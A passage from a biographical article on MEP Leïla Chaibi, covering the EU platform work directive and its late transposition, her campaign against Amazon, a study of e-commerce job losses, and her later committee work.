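Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission then met in trilogues, the closed talks that settle an EU law's final wording, and reached a deal after an all-night session in December 2023. In her press release *Uber n'a pas fait sa loi en Europe !*, published by La France insoumise, Chaibi called the result an advance but "far from" Parliament's ambitious mandate. She welcomed a requirement that national authorities check a platform's other workers once one of them had won employee status. She also praised the reversed burden of proof, although nine months earlier she had used that term for the weaker option France preferred.

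The deal failed because too few governments supported it. Negotiators agreed on a new version in February 2024, without an EU list of criteria, and employment ministers reached a political agreement on it on 11 March. Toulouse7's *Les droits des travailleurs Uber ou Deliveroo seront protégés* (2024) reported the agreement the next morning as the end of several weeks of deadlock. The Council formally adopted the law only on 14 October 2024, when no government voted against and Germany alone abstained, according to Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026), a commentator's essay on the law's slow progress since. So France, which had resisted a strong presumption throughout, voted for it. The law is Directive (EU) 2024/2831, officially dated 23 October.

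| | Chaibi's draft of 2020 | Directive (EU) 2024/2831 |
|---|---|---|
| Services | Offline, such as rides and meal deliveries | Online and offline |
| Employment status | Employees' rights for everyone who hires out labour to a platform | Presumption of employment where facts show that the platform directs and controls the work |
| Explaining the algorithm | Public description of the main parameters and their relative weight | Information for workers on systems that monitor them or make decisions about them |
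| Changing the algorithm | Collective bargaining | Consultation of workers' representatives |
| Automated suspension or dismissal | No specific rule | Only a human may decide |
| Sensitive data | General EU data protection law | Ban on inferring workers' emotional state or predicting union activity |

On employment status, the directive is clearly weaker than the draft. As Chaibi wanted, it has no list of criteria, but the presumption of employment is not automatic. It applies only if the facts indicate direction and control, and national law determines what counts as control. Haddad's warning that tests would differ between countries may therefore prove correct.

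The directive and Chaibi's draft are more evenly matched on algorithms. The directive requires platforms to consult workers but lets them go ahead despite objections, which is much weaker than the bargaining Chaibi proposed. But it also bans dismissal by software and limits the use of psychological data, and her draft had nothing like either. Most of the directive's rules on algorithms also cover people who really are self-employed, so workers can claim those rights without first settling their employment status, as in Chaibi's draft.

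### Who won the directive?

La France insoumise's deputies in the National Assembly state in *Le gouvernement refuse de transposer la directive sur la présomption de salariat* (2026) that Chaibi wrested the directive from the liberals.

She has a good claim to part of the credit. She had a draft ready before the Commission did, negotiated for her group on both the 2021 report and the directive, and gave couriers a hearing they would not otherwise have had. She considers the people's lobby a decisive factor in the result, which is plausible, though the main evidence is her own testimony.

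Other people had more power over the text than Chaibi. Elisabetta Gualmini, an Italian Social Democrat, was Parliament's rapporteur on the directive and led its side in the trilogues, while Chaibi was one of several shadow rapporteurs. Schmit was responsible for the Commission's proposal and, by Chaibi's account, had wanted it to go further. Radtke helped bring in the centre-right, part of which supported the presumption because companies that evade labour law undercut those that obey it. The Spanish government helped stop the weaker Czech compromise. Judges had been reclassifying platform workers for years, which made it hard for the Commission to leave the law as it was.

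The phrase about the liberals is also misleading, because Renew was divided and at the hearing Chaibi thanked Macron's MEPs for voting for Parliament's position. It is fairer to call her one of the directive's most persistent advocates, who helped make the presumption of employment a demand that larger groups could support.

### The deadline of 2 December 2026

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Four of the 27 met the deadline, as Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into law. Malta and Cyprus already had rules giving platform workers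 employment status. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published a work plan.

Because of the delay, a courier in Paris cannot yet use the presumption against a platform. Under EU case law, as Thoughts of a European explains, a person can invoke an untransposed directive against the state but not against a private company. French judges must interpret existing law in the light of the directive where they can, but they cannot overturn a statute that treats registered platform workers as independent. The courier could sue the state for damages, but that would take years.

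France had announced in September that it would be late. The labour minister, Jean-Pierre Farandou, told the news agency AFP that transposition would be difficult even before the end of Macron's term in 2027, according to Boursorama's *Travailleurs des plateformes* (2026). He hoped at least to have a bill ready, but doubted that Parliament could vote on it before its session ended in February. *Travailleurs des plateformes*, published by the government's information site Vie publique, gives the further reason that budget debates had filled the parliamentary calendar in the second half of 2026. LFI's deputies argue that the government arranged the calendar to prevent a vote and would rather pay a fine than confront the platforms. But the budget takes up time every autumn, and the government, which had known the deadline for two years, appointed experts to prepare the transposition only in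 February 2026.

Those experts delivered their report on 2 November. They recommend new rights for platform workers and more transparency about the algorithms that match them with customers, with particular attention to drivers and couriers. According to Duffour (2026), in *Statut des travailleur·euses de plateforme*, a critical opinion article in the left-wing weekly Politis, they would keep self-employment as the default, and anyone who wanted employee status would still have to go to a labour court. Duffour reports the experts' arguments that many workers do not want to become employees, that a presumption of employment could hold back the economy, and that stricter rules might lead to more evasion. They cite Deliveroo, which left Spain after the country introduced such a presumption. Duffour replies that the desire for autonomy is hard to reconcile with constant control by an app, and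 that losing a company unwilling to protect its workers is not a bad sign.

The directive requires a presumption of employment that platforms can rebut. Some workers surely prefer self-employment, and this leaves room for those who really work independently. The Commission could challenge a French law without the presumption, however soon Parliament passed it.

LFI's deputies made the same point in September, after the experts had presented their conclusions. In their statement, they credited Chaibi with the directive but did not quote her. She had made her own case against the government during the negotiations. In February 2024, Politis quoted her in a headline as saying that Macron was defending the platforms' interests against those of workers. In 2023, she had told the Assemblée nationale that she feared for employees well beyond delivery and transport. She argued that if platforms could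 give orders without paying for labour rights and social protection, other employers might replace their staff with people who were self-employed only on paper.

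## Amazon, re-election and the second term in Parliament

Chaibi began campaigning against Amazon in 2020, alongside her work on platforms. Amazon's warehouse workers already had employment contracts, so she objected instead to the company's close monitoring of them, constant pressure to work faster and hostility to unions. She also accused it of avoiding tax and ruining small shops.

### The letter to Bezos and the warehouse visits

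In 2020 Amazon advertised two jobs for "intelligence analysts" who would watch for threats to the company. The adverts listed trade union organising among these threats, alongside terrorism, hate groups and "hostile political leaders". Applicants needed French and Spanish, which suggested some of the monitoring would take place in Europe. Amazon withdrew the adverts after protests, saying the inaccurate description of the role was a mistake.

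On 7 October, Chaibi and 37 other Members of the European Parliament asked in an *Open letter addressed to the CEO of Amazon, Jeff Bezos* (2020) who the hostile politicians were and whether Amazon had already spied on MEPs. Chaibi initiated the letter. Seventeen signatories sat in her group, 20 were Social Democrats or Greens, and one, Krzysztof Hetman of Poland, came from the centre-right. The adverts are good evidence that someone at Amazon had planned to monitor union organising, but they do not show that anyone had spied on a politician.

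Chaibi also went on what she called an "Amazon Tour" of French sites where the company was building or planning warehouses. She spoke about working conditions, pollution and the "thousand trucks a day" that she said would ruin the lives of people nearby. With the Spanish MEP María Eugenia Rodríguez Palop, she organised a Europe-wide hearing of Amazon workers, similar to the one she had organised for couriers. She said the workers all described the same surveillance and pressure on unions, whatever language they spoke.

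That remark comes from La France insoumise's *Black Friday* (2021), a press release announcing that Chaibi would visit the warehouse at Brétigny-sur-Orge, south of Paris, on 26 November 2021. Workers at at least five French warehouses, backed by two unions, planned to strike that day for higher wages, voluntary overtime and a bonus equal to what Amazon earned from Black Friday. The strikes were part of Make Amazon Pay, an international coalition of more than 70 unions and campaign groups. Its members included the Progressive International, a left-wing network, and Chaibi sits on that network's board. The party also celebrated two recent local campaigns that had stopped new Amazon warehouses in France, but did not credit her with either success.

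### The study behind the 82,000 jobs

Amazon often pointed to the jobs it created. To find out how many jobs online shopping destroyed, Chaibi and the French branch of Friends of the Earth commissioned a study from two economists at the consultancy Kavala Capital. Mouradian and Kuhanathan (2020), in *Heading towards job cuts*, used data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, on seven countries between 2009 and 2018. They grouped firms by country, year, industry and size, and estimated an equation that, in simplified form, reads:

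ln L = α + β₁ ln K + β₂ ln I + β₃ ln W + β₄E + fixed effects + error

Here L is the number of employees, K is investment, I is what firms spend on goods and services, W is the real wage and E is the share of households buying that type of product online. The fixed effects account for lasting differences between countries, industries and firm sizes, and for events that affect everyone in a given year. The important number is β₄, which measures how employment changes as online shopping spreads, with the other factors held constant. The economists combined these estimates with the actual growth in online shopping to calculate how many jobs it had created or destroyed.

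| Non-food trade in France, 2009–2018 | Estimated effect on jobs |
|---|---|
| Retailers with fewer than 20 employees | −121,000 |
| Retailers with 20–249 employees | −9,000 |
| Larger retailers | +16,000 |
| Wholesalers | +32,000 |
| Net effect | −82,000 |

*E-commerce et emploi* (2022), a follow-up by Les Amis de la Terre, the environmental group that co-sponsored the study, gives the total as 82,000. That figure excludes the study's estimate of almost 70,000 jobs lost in services such as travel planning and holiday rentals.

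The figure does not isolate Amazon's effect. According to a report on Vie publique, almost 200,000 French businesses had online shops, and supermarket chains were prominent among them. European Data Journalism Network's *Is Amazon destroying more jobs than it creates?* (2021) quotes two estimates of Amazon's share of the French online market, 22 and 53 per cent. If the lower estimate is right, it is hard to blame Amazon for most of the loss.

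A more serious weakness is in the data on delivery, where online shopping should create jobs. Mouradian and Kuhanathan found no significant effect on road freight and suggested that their data might have missed some workers, such as drivers posted from abroad. The statistics also left out the self-employed, including many of the couriers for whom Chaibi was demanding employee status. Counting these workers could make the net job loss smaller, but the loss of shop jobs would be unchanged.

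The two economists acknowledged that earlier research had reached mixed conclusions. Biagi and Falk, whose model they adapted, had found no job losses from e-commerce in ten European countries between 2002 and 2010. Another study found a slight overall gain from digital technology in Switzerland, while a third found losses in retail across 35 European countries. The method also cannot fully separate the effects of online shopping from those of other changes. If small French shops were struggling for some other reason while more people shopped online, the estimate could include losses that online shopping did not cause.

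The study is also inconsistent. It gives the average effect across the seven countries as 0.04 per cent in the text and 0.4 per cent in a table. Its best-known finding was that small and medium-sized firms lost six jobs for every job created in a large one. La France insoumise (2020) repeated this when Chaibi published the study, but the study's figures for French retail give a ratio of about eight to one. It is reasonable to conclude that online shopping hurt small French shops, but 82,000 is a rough estimate.

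### Amazon loses its passes

EMPL first tried to question Amazon in 2021. Computer Weekly's *Amazon lobbyists banned from European Parliament* lists four occasions when, according to the committee, the company refused to cooperate. In 2021, Bezos declined to testify and Amazon sent a written answer. Its representatives declined another hearing around the same time. In December 2023, planned visits to warehouses in Germany and Poland did not take place, and in January 2024 Amazon declined another hearing, citing short notice.

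Chaibi then called on Parliament to shut out the company's lobbyists. At EMPL's request, the quaestors, the MEPs responsible for members' administrative affairs, authorised withdrawing Amazon's 14 long-term passes on 27 February 2024. The committee's chair, the Romanian liberal Dragoș Pîslaru, said in the European Parliament's *14 long-term access badges for representatives of Amazon revoked* that Amazon's approach had disrespected Parliament and EU citizens. Only the agrochemical company Monsanto had lost its passes before, in 2017.

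Chaibi shares the credit for the ban on Amazon representatives. Agence Europe's *European Parliament suspends access badges for Amazon representatives* (2024) names Nikolaj Villumsen, a Danish member of her political group, as one of the initiators. More than 20 campaign groups had also asked for the ban.

In *Setting the record straight about our engagement with the European Parliament*, Amazon rejected the accusation that it avoided scrutiny and denied having cancelled the warehouse visit. It said it had warned the committee early on that hosting a large delegation would be difficult between November and January, its busiest months. The committee could come only on 18 or 20 December, so Amazon offered other dates. It pointed out that it had taken part in other parliamentary hearings and had let EU researchers interview warehouse staff. It admitted declining the January hearing, which it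 called "clearly one-sided". The Christmas rush is a reasonable excuse for postponing a visit, but it does much less to explain the missed hearings, and Amazon could have challenged a one-sided discussion by attending.

Despite the ban, Amazon's lobbyists could enter the building if someone signed them in, the way couriers entered when Chaibi invited them. *EU Parliament snubs Amazon from hearing over representative dispute* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the company still had at least 66 meetings with MEPs about technology laws.

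In October 2024, after the European election, Amazon wrote to the EMPL committee to repair relations. The committee decided not to consider returning the lobby passes until Amazon had attended a hearing and received MEPs at a warehouse. In *Lawmakers seek Amazon visit and hearing before restoring lobby access to Parliament*, Chaibi told Kroet (2024) that "only sanctions work".

The hearing took place on 26 June 2025, without Amazon. EMPL had asked for Russell Grandinetti, a senior vice-president. Amazon offered two vice-presidents based in Europe instead, arguing that they knew the subject better, but the committee refused them. Amazon had some grounds for complaint, since it had been willing to send people who could answer questions. Chaibi called for an end to all contracts with Amazon. EMPL kept the ban and, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon's European Parliament lobbying ban extended*,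 rejected the company's proposal for a private meeting in Washington between one of its executives and Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola.

Amazon finally attended on 28 January 2026. David Zapolsky, its head of global affairs and legal matters, spoke by video from Seattle, and two vice-presidents came in person. Chaibi had invited workers from Brétigny to Brussels for the occasion. One of them, the union representative Joseph Mukoko, said beforehand that a third of the warehouse's union members kept their membership secret for fear of retaliation. According to The Brussels Times' *US tech giant Amazon finally faces EU lawmakers over warehouse conditions*, Amazon denied using technology to monitor workers and said it recognised their right to join a union. It did not explain how it used technology to set productivity targets.

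Chaibi called the hearing "a victory for workers" and said it would be "incomprehensible" to give the passes back at that point, because Parliament would lose its leverage. Five weeks later, Parliament's administration began the procedure to return them. Agence Europe's *Amazon lobbyists should, in principle, regain their permanent European Parliament access badges* (2026) explains that EMPL had confirmed in writing that Amazon had met its original request. Returning the passes still depended on a successful warehouse visit, with a review after six months.

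The ban helped bring Amazon's executives before the committee. But EMPL had made the passes depend on the company's cooperation with MEPs, so Amazon could satisfy the committee without changing anything in its warehouses. Chaibi and the Brétigny workers wanted to use the passes to obtain better working conditions.

### Head of delegation and "pirate" MEP

LFI's MEPs unanimously chose Chaibi as president of their delegation on 22 June 2022. She succeeded Manuel Bompard, who had won a seat in the National Assembly (La France insoumise, *Leïla Chaibi désignée présidente de la délégation France insoumise au Parlement européen*, 2022). Biographical accounts still give her this title, but they rely on reporting from 2022.

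In March 2023, shortly before her maternity leave, Chaibi criticised Parliament's rules because an MEP on maternity leave could neither vote nor send a replacement, so the people she represented lost a vote. She proposed allowing MEPs on parental leave to vote remotely or transfer their vote to a colleague.

Her book *Députée pirate* ("Pirate MEP"), written with Cyril Pocréaux and published in January 2024, recounts her arrival in Parliament and her fight for platform workers. The subtitle, "how I infiltrated the European machine", presents her as an outsider who learned to use an institution built for other people. She describes Parliament as a complicated and muffled place, where lobbyists have great influence and it is hard to interest colleagues in what happens outside. She argues that an MEP from a small group can still get something done by making deals with opponents. The first agreement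 on the directive had just collapsed when the book appeared, so she made this case before knowing whether the campaign would succeed.

Politis recommended the book to readers who had lost hope that politicians could change people's lives, and the feminist magazine Causette called it a "short but powerful account". In *Députée pirate*, a review on his personal blog, Bortzmeyer (2024) was more critical, though he found the book lively and very clear. He thought its title misleading because Chaibi did not belong to the Pirate Party and had entered Parliament by election, not infiltration. He also concluded from her story that Parliament is an empty shell because it cannot propose laws and needs the Council's agreement to pass them. But the Council also needs Parliament's agreement for most EU laws, including the platform directive, which is why Chaibi's negotiations mattered.

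She has also tried to explain the institution on TikTok, with videos of the MEPs' hairdressing salon, the building's work cubicles and the lobbyists. By one count, she had the fourth-most likes of any MEP.

### Re-election and new committees

In the European election of June 2024, LFI's list, again led by Manon Aubry, won 9.89 per cent of the vote and nine of France's 81 seats, three more than in 2019. Chaibi was among the nine elected.

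She returned to EMPL and joined the committee on the internal market and consumer protection (IMCO). She also sits on the special committee on the housing crisis. *Leila Chaibi*, a page on MP of the Week, a website that compiles Parliament's records, lists 12 files on which The Left had made her shadow rapporteur by June 2026. Their subjects include private pensions, the protection of children online, the safety of products sold over the internet and the simplification of the EU's rules on artificial intelligence.

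With the housing report, 2025/2070(INI), Chaibi returned to the issue she had campaigned on with Jeudi Noir. Parliament uses non-binding own-initiative reports like this one to set out its position and influence the Commission. Chaibi became shadow rapporteur in April 2025 and declared eight meetings on the file over the next ten months. The first was with the European association of estate agents, whose French colleagues Jeudi Noir used to surprise with confetti. She also met social landlords, housing cooperatives, organisations for homeless people and a community land trust in Brussels, which keeps homes affordable by keeping ownership of the land beneath them.

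Since August 2025, Chaibi has been shadow rapporteur on another own-initiative report, 2025/2133(INI), about protecting workers in subcontracting chains. In such a chain, a company pays a second firm to do a job, and that firm may pay a third, so the workers' legal employer can be several steps away from the company that sets the price. All three of her declared meetings on the report were with European trade union federations, representing construction, food and transport workers.

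The file closest to her earlier campaigns is 2025/2080(INL), on algorithmic management and artificial intelligence at work. It is a legislative initiative report, which Parliament can use to formally ask the Commission to propose a law. The Commission may refuse but must give reasons. The file covers workplaces in general, while the platform directive's rules on algorithms protect only people who work through platforms and exclude, for example, an employee in an ordinary warehouse where software sets the pace.

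The Left appointed Chaibi its shadow rapporteur in April 2025. Over the next two months, she discussed the file with a federation of industrial unions, an organisation representing managers, the European Trade Union Confederation and the labour law scholar Valerio De Stefano. She also met France Digitale, which lobbies for start-ups. In November 2025 she met the International Labour Organization to discuss artificial intelligence in the workplace.
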